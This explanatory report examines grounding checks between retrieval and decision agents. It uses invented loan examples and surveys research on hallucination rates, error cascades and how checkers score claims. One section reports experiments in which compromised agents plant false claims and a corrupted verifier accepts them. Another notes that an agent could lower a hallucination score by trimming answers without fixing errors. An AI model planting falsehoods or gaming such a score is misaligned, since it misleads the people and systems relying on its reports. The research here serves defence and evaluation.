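# Grounding Checks Between a Retrieval Agent and a Decision Agent: How Well They Stop Unsupported Claims

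## What a grounding check decides

A grounding check judges whether an AI system's source documents support what it wrote. A company might run one on a chatbot's answers before customers see them. The check can also run between two AI systems, one that writes a report and another that acts on it.

Both systems rely on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce a plausible reply to a prompt. An AI agent combines such a model with software that lets it use tools, store information and take actions, so it can pursue a goal over many steps. Designers intend agents to run without continuous human intervention, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five foreign cyber security agencies.

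A model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data and usually excludes a company's private files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works around this by fetching relevant passages from a collection of documents and adding them to the prompt, so the model can answer from them. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the manual for a commercial checker, calls an answer grounded if it keeps closely to the supplied information and avoids speculation and fabrication. Even with the right passages, the model can misread them or fill a gap with something plausible but false (a "hallucination"). It can also answer from its training data instead, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the output often carries no clear sign of this.

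Developers often chain agents so that each one processes the previous one's output, a pattern Microsoft calls sequential orchestration. In the shortest such chain, a *retrieval agent* searches documents and writes a report of what they contain, and a *decision agent* receives the report and chooses or carries out an action. The *handoff* is the point where one agent's output becomes the other's input.

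### An invented loan application

In an invented example, a company called Marlow Joinery applies to a lender for a loan. Marlow's accounts show borrowings of £4.2 million at the end of 2025, up from £3.1 million a year earlier. The lender's retrieval agent reads the accounts and reports on Marlow's debt to a decision agent, which approves or refuses loans. The report contains three claims. A *claim* is any statement that someone could check on its own.

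"Marlow owed £4.2 million at the end of 2025" is *grounded* because the accounts support it. "Marlow's bank has agreed to extend its loan to 2030" is *unsupported* because nothing in the accounts supports or contradicts it. "Marlow's borrowings fell during 2025" is *contradicted* because the accounts show a rise. Unsupported and contradicted claims are both *ungrounded*.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), which sets out a scheme for labelling sentences in summaries, puts these distinctions in logical terms. Let D be the source document, E all knowledge from outside it, and s the sentence being tested. The sentence contradicts the document if D implies not-s. If D implies neither s nor not-s, the sentence is "out-dependent" when D and E together imply s, and fabricated when they do not. For a lender who wants decisions to rest on the accounts, both out-dependent and fabricated sentences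 are unsupported.

Checkers differ in what they count as grounded. The accounts never state the figure 35%, but they imply that Marlow's borrowings rose by about that much, so the claim is grounded by the logical definition. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a checker in two tiers. In the stricter tier, even reasonable inferences lower the score, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. *WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing company question-answering tools, is looser in one respect. Its instructions to the model that judges answers count common knowledge as supported, even if the retrieved passages don't contain it.

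### Grounded is not the same as true

Suppose Marlow's accountant left a £2 million loan from a director out of the accounts. Marlow then owed £6.2 million, and the report's figure of £4.2 million is false. The figure is still grounded because it matches the accounts, so a checker working as designed will pass it. Now suppose the report adds that Marlow's founder ran an earlier business that went bankrupt in 2019. This is true, the model learned it in training, and a lender would want to know it. But the accounts contain nothing about it, so the checker will flag it as unsupported.

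Researchers distinguish whether a claim is correct from whether the evidence supports it. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for businesses, uses "correctness" to mean that an answer contains the expected facts and "faithfulness" to mean that the available evidence supports its claims, and an answer can have either without the other. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) treated a claim as factual if a Wikipedia page supported it, but acknowledged that a model's correct claims could fail this test because the page lacked the information.

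*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) makes a finer division. It tests models that describe places from a written brief, and it labels every claim for both its source and its correctness. In the paper's worked example, the brief lists 79 restaurants, and one claim in the answer gets this wrong. Another claim gives a number of transit stations, about which the brief has no information. Both claims fail, but the first is a reading error and the second is an invention, and a model can be good at avoiding one and bad at avoiding the other. Correct outside knowledge, like the founder's bankruptcy, gets the label "recall".

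Neither labelling scheme covers Marlow's missing loan, though. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* assumes that the document and the outside world do not conflict, and the places test counts a claim taken from the brief as true if it represents the brief correctly. That is reasonable for measuring how well a model reads, but a lender can't assume that the brief matches the outside world.

One of Microsoft's examples shows how an answer can match its source and still be wrong. A customer asks for the current interest rate, the chatbot answers 5%, and the source document gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The checker flags the answer and offers 4.5% as the correction. If the rate has risen to 5% since July 2024, this correction replaces a right answer with an outdated one and omits the date that would have warned the reader. Microsoft tells its customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date,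 but the check cannot verify that they have.

### From verdict to action

A *checker* is the program or model that judges whether claims are grounded. A *gate* is a checker plus a rule for what happens to the message after the check. The same verdict can lead to very different results depending on the rule.

AWS's product, for example, takes three inputs: the source text, the question, and the text to check. In the loan case these would be Marlow's accounts, the question "How much does this company owe?" and the retrieval agent's report. The checker evaluates multiple source documents together. The text to check is limited to 5,000 characters, perhaps 800 words of English, so a longer report has to be checked in pieces.

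The checker then returns a grounding score, and the gate compares it with a threshold that the operator sets anywhere from 0 to 0.99. With a threshold of 0.7, any text that scores below 0.7 fails. A higher threshold stops more ungrounded text, but it also stops more grounded text. A separate score measures relevance, because a statement can be grounded and still not answer the question. A correct account of Marlow's rent would be an example here.

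In one of AWS's banking examples, the source gives 23.99% as the charge for paying a credit card bill late, but the answer gives it as the card's transaction charge. AWS classes the answer as ungrounded. A program that only looked for matching numbers would have let it through, because 23.99% appears in the source.

The operator decides what happens to a text that fails the check. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, the technical reference for the setting, lists two options. BLOCK replaces the text with a fixed message, and NONE lets it through and only reports the detection. With NONE, the decision agent could receive the claim that Marlow's borrowings fell and approve the loan, even though the check had correctly flagged the claim in a log. Other designs try to repair the message. Microsoft's correction feature rewrites the failing passage. In *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026), a design for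 agents that investigate computer failures, a low score sends the report back for rewriting, and a very low one sends the agents back to investigate again.

### The four outcomes

Any message that reaches a gate is either grounded or ungrounded, and the gate either flags it or passes it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lender's gate screens 1,000 reports in a year and blocks any it flags. Auditors later compare every report with its source accounts and count it as ungrounded if it contains at least one ungrounded claim.

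| | Gate flags the report | Gate passes the report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded report | 80 (correct block) | 20 (missed error) | 100 |
| Grounded report | 45 (false block) | 855 (correct pass) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

A missed error may lead the lender to approve a loan it should have refused. A false block delays a sound application or sends a good report back for an unnecessary rewrite. The auditors score the gate only on whether claims match the documents, so they record the £4.2 million figure, which omits the director's loan, as a correct pass.

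The *base rate* is the share of reports that are ungrounded before any check (here 100 of 1,000, or 10%). The *detection rate* is the share of ungrounded reports that the gate flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of grounded reports that the gate flags (45 of 900, or 5%). *Precision* is the share of flagged reports that are ungrounded (80 of 125, or 64%).

The gate wrongly blocks only one grounded report in twenty, but grounded reports outnumber ungrounded ones nine to one, so more than a third of the reports it blocks are grounded. If only 1% of reports were ungrounded, the same gate's precision would drop to about 14%. The gate still reduces the share of ungrounded reports among those reaching the decision agent from 10% to about 2.3% (20 of 875).

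All of these rates can be calculated per claim instead of per report, and the two versions can differ greatly. For example, a checker might wrongly flag 5% of grounded claims, and a gate might block any report with a flagged claim. A report with 20 claims, all grounded, would then have a 64% chance of being wrongly blocked (1 − 0.95²⁰), if the checker's errors are independent.

Published results need the same care. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong figures in a chain of four agents that wrote financial analyses, and put gates at the handoffs. They report a false-positive rate of 0.4%, which is one mistaken intervention out of 266. In this report's terms, that is one minus the precision. It is not the share of correct figures that the gates wrongly flagged, which an operator needs to predict how much sound work a gate will delay.

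The *survival rate* is the share of early errors that remain in the final output. Suppose 15 of the lender's 20 missed reports carry their error into the final loan decision, and 6 of the 80 blocked reports still contain the error after being rewritten. The survival rate is then 21%. This rate can differ from the share of errors the gate missed. Singh and Pawar's gates caught 76.9% of the planted errors and missed 23.1%, but only 16.2% survived into the final report. Some errors disappear without being caught, presumably because a later agent didn't use the figure. With no gates, about four in ten of the planted errors were absent from the final report.

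### When the reader is a program

A loan officer who reads that Marlow's borrowings fell can check the accounts, but a decision agent may not have access to them. In the chains that Singh and Pawar describe, each agent receives only the previous agent's text, without the source documents or any confidence score. In their example, the first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second calculates a percentage increase from the wrong figure, and the third writes a paragraph on cost pressures and supply chains. The fourth, which can check only whether the text is consistent with itself, approves it.

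The form of the report makes this worse. An agent investigating a computer failure may write that a processor ran above 95% of capacity, which it measured, and that this probably caused a slowdown elsewhere, which it guessed. Kamelhar points out that neither an engineer nor an automated repair system can tell the measurement from the guess unless the checking layer marks the difference. The engineer is more likely than the repair system to ask which is which.

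The other problem is that agents can act faster than people can supervise them, as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes. Its example is a made-up inventory figure that causes later steps to order far too much or too little stock. IMDA considers having a person approve everything a weak remedy, because people who must watch agents continuously grow tired of alerts and start to approve things without proper scrutiny. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents can outpace human monitoring and leave hallucinations uncaught, and they describe a failure in which later agents accept hallucinated outputs as true.

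Those are scenarios rather than counts of incidents. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, lists cascading failures, in which false signals spread through automated pipelines, among its top ten risks for agents. It says that early adopters have already experienced the risks on that list.

The joint guidance, which the American agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, recommends strict boundaries and operational controls wherever one agent hands work to another. It also recommends that operators confirm critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources. The most specific instructions come from a vendor, AWS, whose *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* deals with shared memory, a store that several agents write to and read from. Unlike a false claim in a message, which reaches one recipient, a false claim in shared memory "becomes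 ground truth for every agent that reads it next", according to AWS.

AWS therefore tells developers to run the grounding check before anything enters memory, and to add a second model as a judge where the stakes are high. It advises against relying on a model's own report of its uncertainty, since a model can sound just as confident about something it made up. When a check catches a hallucination, the system should mark everything the agent that produced it stored during the session for re-checking, and alert the other agents so that they can discard what they have already read. In the loan case, the decision agent would learn that the claim about falling borrowings had failed the check even if it had read the claim an hour earlier, but this helps only if it has not yet approved the loan. AWS rates the risk of going without these measures as "medium" and gives no figures for how often the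 checks are wrong.

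## How often ungrounded claims arise and what later agents do with them

The loan example assumed that one report in ten contains an ungrounded claim. Measured rates range from below that to nearly one in two, depending on the models, the questions and how ungrounded claims are counted.

### A simulated customer with a short brief

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a test environment in which AI agents handle business requests such as changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to software. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the customer or employee, working from a short brief of facts with instructions to invent nothing. The agent updates records based on what this simulated user tells it. The simulated user's job is therefore much like a retrieval agent's, although reading a few lines is easier than searching a company's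 accounts.

The team audited 19,390 of the simulated customer's messages and labelled 6.33% of them ungrounded. They used that label only if a message contradicted the evidence or made an unsupported claim that could change what the agent did next, such as whose account it opened. The evidence was the brief and everything either side had already written.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 judged every message separately and agreed on 97% of them. They debated the other 500 for up to five rounds. The model that had chosen "ungrounded" first named the disputed claim and the rule it broke, and the other replied. From the second round, either could change its verdict. They reached agreement on 443 messages, judging 308 of them grounded, and still disagreed on the other 57.

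Two people then reviewed 120 messages without seeing the judges' labels. Both agreed with all 60 of the "grounded" labels in the sample. Of the 60 "ungrounded" labels, one reviewer confirmed 32 and the other 30, and they settled on 34 after discussing their differences. If that share holds across the whole audit, the true rate is nearer 3.6% than 6.33%, plus whatever both judges missed. (Sixty confirmed labels can't rule out a few percent of misses.)

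The audit also counts an ungrounded claim only when it first appears. Once an invented order number has entered the conversation, it becomes part of the evidence, and a later message that repeats it counts as grounded. The 6.33% figure therefore estimates how often new errors enter and excludes those that are repeated.

The simulated customer was the same model throughout, but its rate of ungrounded claims ranged from 0.39% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.88% with GPT-5.2. A plausible reason is that some agents asked more often for details the brief didn't contain, which gave the customer more chances to make them up. Nobody has checked the figures for individual agents by hand, but if the pattern is real, a retrieval agent's error rate depends partly on what the decision agent asks it for.

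### Answers about the law

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examines a task closer to the retrieval agent's work. It analyses answers to 317 questions, some about the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and others, in French, about Luxembourg's civil code. The answers came from eight systems, each combining one of two search methods (BM25, which matches words, or E5, which matches meanings) with one of four language models. None of the four models is current, and the newest is GPT-5, so today's best models may well do better.

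Between 1.2% and 17.9% of the claims were ungrounded, depending on the system and the body of law. Between 8.3% and 48.3% of the answers contained at least one such claim. About six in ten of those answers contained exactly one.

The share of claims that are ungrounded and the share of answers containing one can give very different comparisons between systems. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 with BM25 wrote about 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of its claims were ungrounded, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one. Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model paired with E5, wrote about six claims per answer. Its share of ungrounded claims was three times as high, at 4.7%, but its share of answers containing one was almost the same, at 21.5%. Even an error-free gate that blocks every report containing an ungrounded claim would therefore stop about the same share of reports from either system.

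Changing the search method from BM25 to E5 also raised GPT-5's share of affected GDPR answers from 20.1% to 36.2%. In a separate set of 142 questions written by legal experts, those built on a false assumption also produced high rates. In the loan case, a decision agent that asks why Marlow's borrowings fell may lead the retrieval agent to explain a fall that never happened.

Das and colleagues count contradicted claims separately. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, 16.6% of answers contained a contradicted claim, but only 8.3% contained an ungrounded claim of any sort, so some contradicted claims must not have been counted as ungrounded. The two counts presumably use different comparisons, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share of merely unsupported claims.

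### What the next agent can do with a claim

Suppose the retrieval agent wrongly reports that Marlow's bank has agreed to extend Marlow's loan to 2030, and a second agent uses the report to write a credit summary for the decision agent. The second agent may repeat the claim or build on it, for example by adding that Marlow faces no refinancing pressure this decade. That addition is harder to trace back to the invented claim because it doesn't mention the bank.

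The second agent may also soften the claim to "the bank is likely to extend", which sounds more careful but has no more support in the accounts. It may drop the claim to save space, or it may correct it, but only if it can detect that the claim is wrong.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, tried to measure how often each of these happens. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a question, and each later agent received the question and all previous answers and wrote an updated answer. The team scored the resulting 1,250 answers for hallucination from 0 (best) to 1.

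The score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains. Jamshidi and colleagues call this attenuation, as opposed to amplification, in which errors grow along the chain. Factual accuracy, a separate measure of agreement with reference facts, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over three agents and from 0.795 to 0.790 over two. The team concludes that later agents remove errors but lose some correct detail.

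They also matched each claim to its closest counterpart in the next answer. By their classification, the next agent corrected 35.2% of claims, softened 19.4%, preserved 21.3% as hallucinations and made 7.3% worse. Another 11.4% had no counterpart, 3.8% were correct claims that the next agent spoiled or needlessly removed, and 1.6% changed in meaning. The categories add up to 100% but leave out correct claims that stayed correct, which should be the most common outcome at an accuracy near 0.79. The denominator of the 35.2% is therefore unclear, and the figure should not be read as the probability that a later agent will fix an error.

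### Later position or better model?

The final score of 0.272 is also the average score of one model, LLaMA-3-70B, over the entire experiment. The two numbers match to six decimal places (0.272413) because LLaMA-3-70B only ever appeared in third place.

GPT-5.3's average of 0.417564 is exactly halfway between the two first-agent scores, 0.412643 and 0.422485, so GPT-5.3 always went first. That leaves DeepSeek-V3 second in every chain. Scores fell from the first position to the third, but because the order of the models never changed, the main runs cannot show whether the drop came from position or from differences between GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. The scores could have been the same even if every agent had ignored the answers before it.

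A smaller comparison in the same paper helps, because it puts the three models in all six possible orders:

| Model in last place | Final hallucination score (two orders) | Final factual accuracy (two orders) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first and 0.332 when it went last. Since the model was the same, this fall of 0.086 suggests that reading earlier answers helps. LLaMA-3-70B averaged 0.267 in last place, another 0.065 lower. So a little over half of the original fall of 0.150 seems to come from position, and the rest from the choice of model. This split is rough because the paper doesn't report the number of runs for each order, and the order GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA-3-70B scored 0.263 here but 0.272 in the main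 runs.

GPT-5.3's accuracy was about 0.79 whether it went first or last, so most of the accuracy decline in the main runs seems to come from the difference between GPT-5.3 and LLaMA-3-70B rather than from passing text along. Revision itself may still reduce accuracy slightly. In a comparison run where a single model revised its own answer, accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.781, while the hallucination score fell from 0.418 to 0.371.

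### What the score can miss

The hallucination score blends two estimates. For the first, the team holds a list of reference facts on each topic. A program turns every claim and every fact into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score of a single claim is then

r = ((1 − s) + λψ) / (1 + λ),

where s is the claim's similarity to the nearest reference fact, ψ reflects its similarity to a set of typical hallucinations, and λ sets how much ψ counts. The program averages r over all the claims in an answer. For the second estimate, a model judge sorts each claim into one of five categories, such as "factually correct" or "fabricated fact", and the program converts the result into a probability of hallucination.

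Similarity scores are poor at detecting contradictions. "Marlow's borrowings rose in 2025" and "Marlow's borrowings fell in 2025" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so their vectors will usually lie close together. The blending rule can make this worse. When an answer's claims lie close to the reference facts, the rule gives more weight to the reference comparison and less to the judge, which might detect that "fell" should be "rose".

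The score can also be wrong in the opposite direction, because a true statement that isn't on the reference list raises it. An agent can therefore lower the score without correcting anything by trimming an answer down to textbook sentences.

The score is also not a percentage of false claims. The first agents in the three-agent chains scored 0.422 with an accuracy of 0.789, and if 42% of their claims had been false, accuracy could not have been above 58%. The result depends partly on the scoring method. When the team removed one part of the method at a time, such as splitting answers into claims, the final score rose from 0.272 to between 0.301 and 0.338. The largest increase, 0.066, is nearly as big as the average improvement per handoff, 0.072.

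A cleaner test would plant a known false claim in the first answer and track it through the chain. *Hallucination Cascade* includes such runs in its design, along with chains of five and seven agents, but reports no results for either.

### When errors grow

The same lead author did plant false claims in another study, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026). Six agents answered 1,317 general-knowledge questions over five rounds, reading one another's answers instead of passing a text down a line. The amplification factor is the agents' combined hallucination rate in the last round divided by that in the first, so a factor above 1 means the rate rose.

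Without interference, errors stayed level or shrank slightly, changing by a factor of 0.94 in one table and 1.00 in another. The factor rose to 1.28 when one compromised agent planted false claims, and to 1.12 when two did so in coordination. The most damaging type of attack, at 1.45, was a corrupted verifier biased towards accepting false claims. Under attack, errors also grew more with more agents (1.18 with three, 1.61 with twelve) and with more rounds of discussion.

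The mathematical model behind the study treats errors somewhat like an infection:

H(t+1) = P·H(t) + ε.

H(t) lists each agent's hallucination rate in round t, the matrix P describes how strongly each agent takes on the others' errors, and ε stands for new errors. The largest eigenvalue of P is roughly the factor by which H grows or shrinks with each repeated round. Old errors die out if its absolute value is below 1 and multiply if it is above 1.

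The entries of P come from a formula in which a claim spreads more easily when its author is confident, the two agents already agree, and the author is well connected. The experiment then uses this formula and a random draw to decide whether one agent's answer reaches another. Some of the spreading therefore results from the study's assumptions rather than from the behavior of language models.

The sizes of the increases are also uncertain. With the corrupted verifier, the round-by-round figures rise from 0.089 to 0.164, which is a factor of 1.84, not 1.45. The other two attacks show similar mismatches. But in all the tables, errors grew under each attack and did not grow in the clean runs.

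Checking claims against outside evidence cut the hallucination rate under attack from 0.118 to 0.089, a larger drop than from either reducing the influence of unreliable agents or disconnecting them. All three measures together cut it to 0.072. But when Jamshidi randomly altered 30% of the verifier's decisions, the rate rose to 0.119, about the same as with no defence.

### Finding the step where an error began

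When an error reaches the end of a chain, *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines its origin with a counterfactual test. A step is responsible if replacing it with a correct version and rerunning everything after it would make the wrong final answer right. If several steps pass this test, the earliest is the origin.

The team collected 693 records of agents at work, averaging 7.6 steps each. In 443 of the records, the final answer was wrong, and ten graduate annotators traced the origins of these errors by hand. Before discussing their differences, they agreed 98.9% of the time on whether an answer was wrong but only 77.9% on which step had caused the error.

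Models found it much harder to identify the step where an error began. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 models when given the whole record at once, named the right step in 41.1% of the wrong records. Its rate was slightly higher, 45.1%, for retrieval errors, which include summaries that misrepresent what the agent had read. GPT-5 did worse on longer records, finding the origin in 40.3% of those with up to five steps but only 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Reading the record one step at a time and stopping at the first error it saw raised GPT-5's overall rate from 32.7% to 42.7%, but more than tripled the text it had to process.

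The models are from 2025, and the cases are deliberately hard because Liu and colleagues removed every record on which four models had fully agreed. Because of this selection, the 443 wrong answers out of 693 are not a base rate. In every wrong record, the later steps also failed to repair the error, so the collection cannot show how often they succeed. It does show how much a reader can struggle even with the full history, and a decision agent that receives only the final report has far less information.

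### When later agents can help unaided

The agents in *Hallucination Cascade* had no source documents, so any real correction they made had to come from what they had learned in training or from inconsistencies in the earlier answers. Training can help with photosynthesis, which appears many times in any large model's training data. But Marlow's borrowings appear only in Marlow's accounts, so an agent without those accounts could correct a claim about them only if the report contradicted itself, for example by also giving the figures for both years. Singh and Pawar's financial chain was closer to the Marlow case, and 60.7% of the planted errors in it survived when there was no check.

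Later agents are therefore most likely to reduce errors when the subject is common knowledge or the error contradicts other information they can see. It probably also helps if they are told to revise the answer rather than just use it, as in *Hallucination Cascade*. They are least likely to help with plausible claims about private facts, which are what companies use retrieval agents to find.

There is only weak evidence that using different models for different agents helps, even though they might not share the same blind spots. In Jamshidi's attacks, six copies of GPT-5.3 had an amplification factor of 1.49, six of Qwen3.8-Max 1.28 and six of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1.20. A team with two of each had a factor of 1.34, about the average of the three, which made it safer than the GPT-5.3 team but less safe than the other two.

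Access to documents looks more promising. In one comparison by Jamshidi and colleagues, a single agent that could retrieve documents had an accuracy of 0.815, against 0.769 for the three-agent chain without them. Another table in the paper puts the single agent at 0.798, which is still higher. The chain had the better hallucination score, 0.272 against 0.352, but an agent can also improve that score by leaving things out.

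## How a checker compares a claim with its sources

A checker receives the source documents as well as the report, unlike a decision agent that sees only the report. It usually splits the report into claims, rewords each claim so that it makes sense on its own, finds the relevant passages, scores the claim against them, and combines the scores into a verdict.

Suppose a shipping company called Harrow Lines, also invented, applies for a loan. Its annual report says, "Excluding leases, debt fell to $4.1 billion in 2025 from $4.6 billion a year earlier." The retrieval agent writes, "Harrow Lines operates 62 ships. Excluding leases, its debt rose to $4.1 billion in 2025." The number of ships and the amount of debt are right. Only "rose" is wrong, but it makes a company that is paying off debt look like one that is taking on more.

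### Splitting the report into claims

A language model usually does the splitting. For Harrow, it should produce "Harrow Lines operates 62 ships" and "Excluding leases, Harrow Lines's debt rose to $4.1 billion in 2025".

A checker that scores a whole text at once can overlook one false statement among many true ones. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) tested this with an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text supports another. The model caught 52% of flawed news summaries when it checked each summary whole. The paper's own system, HallDetect, uses the same model to check one claim at a time and caught at least 96%. HallDetect also raised more false alarms and searched the source articles differently, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to checking claims separately.

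The debt claim now has the company's name in place of "its". *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) calls this step decontextualization and treats it as the complement of splitting, since it adds information from elsewhere in the text. Suppose the report had also mentioned Harrow's port subsidiary, whose debt really did rise. If the model replaced "its" with the subsidiary's name, the checker would compare the claim with the wrong company's figures. Oukelmoun and colleagues report that pronouns separated from the names they stand for are the main bottleneck in HallDetect because they lead to false contradictions.

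*TriQua* (2026), a method for evaluating factual accuracy, tests whether a claim split from a longer text has lost context it needs. A model reads the claim alone, lists any words that refer to something outside it, and looks for their meaning in the original text. The claim fails if the original makes the meaning clear but the claim leaves it out. It passes if the original is just as vague.

Splitting can also lose a qualifier. If "excluding leases" disappears, the checker may compare Harrow's $4.1 billion with a total that includes leases, say $5.3 billion, and flag a correct report. *TriQua* guards against this by keeping qualifiers attached to each fact. Splitting can also let a false claim pass. A splitter might break the debt sentence into "Harrow had debt of $4.1 billion" and "Harrow's debt changed in 2025". The source supports both, but the false direction of change would be lost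 before any check. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), which deals with evidence that supports only part of a claim, therefore requires the evidence to support the whole claim.

Most splitting errors may be small. *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks long answers to veterinary questions, includes a hand check of 120 randomly chosen splits. Eleven (9%) had problems: five shifted the meaning slightly, three left a statement partly unsplit, two contained an unresolved reference, and one produced an uninformative claim. None invented or dropped anything. Correcting the faulty splits by hand changed their scores by an average of 0.07.

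Some checkers don't need sentences split into separate facts first. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained a small entailment model to check every part of a sentence together. Splitting each sentence into its separate facts, typically two to four, lowered the model's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and raised GPT-4's by only 0.3. Resolving pronouns didn't improve any of the checkers they tried, although it changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. They suspect that a checker can often match "it" to the right thing when the claim and the document share a topic. A wrong match is more likely with financial accounts that cover a parent company and a dozen subsidiaries.

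### Finding the right passage

Harrow's annual report might run to 200 pages, but only one sentence matters for the debt claim. Some checkers search for that sentence. *Deepchecks* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial tool that retrieves passages separately for each statement before scoring it. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) uses a similar method, in which a program finds the source sentences closest in meaning to the claim, adds a few neighbouring sentences on each side, and scores the claim against each resulting snippet.

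If the search misses the right passage, a claim looks unsupported whether the passage supports or contradicts it. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, encountered this problem when they built a test for checkers of computer code. A correct answer often uses a function defined in another file, and a checker without that file can't distinguish the function from an invented one, so they had to add the missing definitions to the evidence.

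The evidence can also be split across two documents. If the 2025 accounts give only the $4.1 billion and the 2024 accounts only the $4.6 billion, neither document alone shows that "rose" is wrong. MiniCheck scores a claim against each document separately and keeps the highest score, which assumes that one document is enough to check the claim. Tang and colleagues found that this worked for their datasets and note that an operator can join several documents where it doesn't.

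### Four ways to score a claim

A checker can compare a claim with a passage in four main ways. A fifth kind of detector works on individual words. The last column of the table below gives each kind's likely verdict on Harrow's debt claim, based on how it works, though individual products may differ.

| Kind of checker | What it does with the claim and the source | What it returns | "Rose to $4.1 billion" |
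|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Searches the source for the claim's numbers and quotations | Found or not found, or a score | Passes |
| Embedding similarity | Turns each text into a vector and compares the two | A similarity score | Usually passes |
| Entailment model | Reads both texts together and estimates whether one supports the other | A probability or label | Usually caught |
| Model judge | Follows a written instruction to decide whether the source supports the claim | A verdict, often with reasons | Usually caught |
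| Token-level detector | Estimates whether the source supports each word | The unsupported words | Should mark "rose" |

#### Matching numbers and quotations

Matching is the simplest method. The program searches the source for the claim's figures and accepts either an exact match or one within a tolerance, which can allow "$4.1 billion" to match "$4.13 billion".

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered check from FlowX.AI, which sells AI systems to businesses. In its worked example, an agent extracts a total of €1,234.56 from an insurance claim. The score gains 0.30 if the figure exactly matches one in the document, 0.40 if it appears beside the right label, such as "Total Due:", and 0.15 each for a valid currency format and a plausible size. If the agent swaps two digits and reports €1,243.56, the figure fails the first two tests and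 the score drops from 1.00 to about 0.30. Further rules check that items add up to the total and that an invoice's date comes before its due date.

Harrow's false debt claim would score 1.00 on the same four tests. The figure is in the source, next to the word "debt", in a valid format and of a plausible size. None of the tests checks the word "rose". But a correct statement that debt fell by 11% would fail a simple search, because the source gives the two amounts but not the percentage.

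If the retrieval agent attaches a quotation to its claim, a program can confirm that the quoted sentence exists in the source. This rules out invented quotations, but not claims that misstate the quotation. The agent could correctly quote "debt fell to $4.1 billion" and still write that debt rose.

Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method, without the company's own software, on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth. In this collection of model answers, people have marked the unsupported parts. The simplified version had an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.556. A version that accepted only exact matches scored 0.551, so the tolerance and arithmetic added little.

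The score of 0.556 is also not much better than flagging every answer without checking it, which would score 0.52 because about 35% of the answers contained an error. On text written from structured records, the method scored 0.776, about the same as the 0.78 from flagging every answer. The 0.78 is based on an error rate of about 64%, which the figures from Răduță and colleagues imply, though they call the method a strong signal for this kind of text.

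They also measured the probability that each method gives a flawed answer a worse score than a sound one, where guessing would give 0.5. The probability was 0.640 for matching and 0.846 for a model judge. Averaging the two methods' scores for each answer gave 0.841, slightly below the judge alone. They suggest giving the judge more weight, or letting either check withhold an answer by itself.

#### Comparing embeddings

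An embedding is a vector that represents a text's meaning. The checker computes one for the source and one for the claim, then takes

distance = 1 − cos(source, claim),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The checker flags a claim whose distance exceeds some threshold.

"Debt fell to $4.1 billion" and "debt rose to $4.1 billion" will usually have similar vectors. A threshold strict enough to separate them would probably also flag many accurate paraphrases. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) found that embedding checks set to catch nearly all hallucinations also flagged at least half of the sound answers on three tests with real model errors.

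Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it can't show which of two texts supports the other. "I am in California" supports "I am in the United States", but the reverse isn't true, and the score is the same in both directions. Embeddings are more useful for finding the right passage than for judging whether it supports the claim.

#### Entailment models

An entailment model processes the source and the claim together, so it can compare "fell" in the source with "rose" in the claim. The standard version gives the probabilities that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. For Harrow's debt claim, the probability of contradiction should be high if the model receives the right sentence from the source.

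Products simplify this output in different ways. HHEM, a model from Vectara, gives a single probability that a response is consistent with its source. In an example from *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), HHEM gives a score of 0.3 to the response "I am in California" when the source is "I am in the United States". The source neither supports nor contradicts the response. Including the user's question with the source improved HHEM's results in that study.

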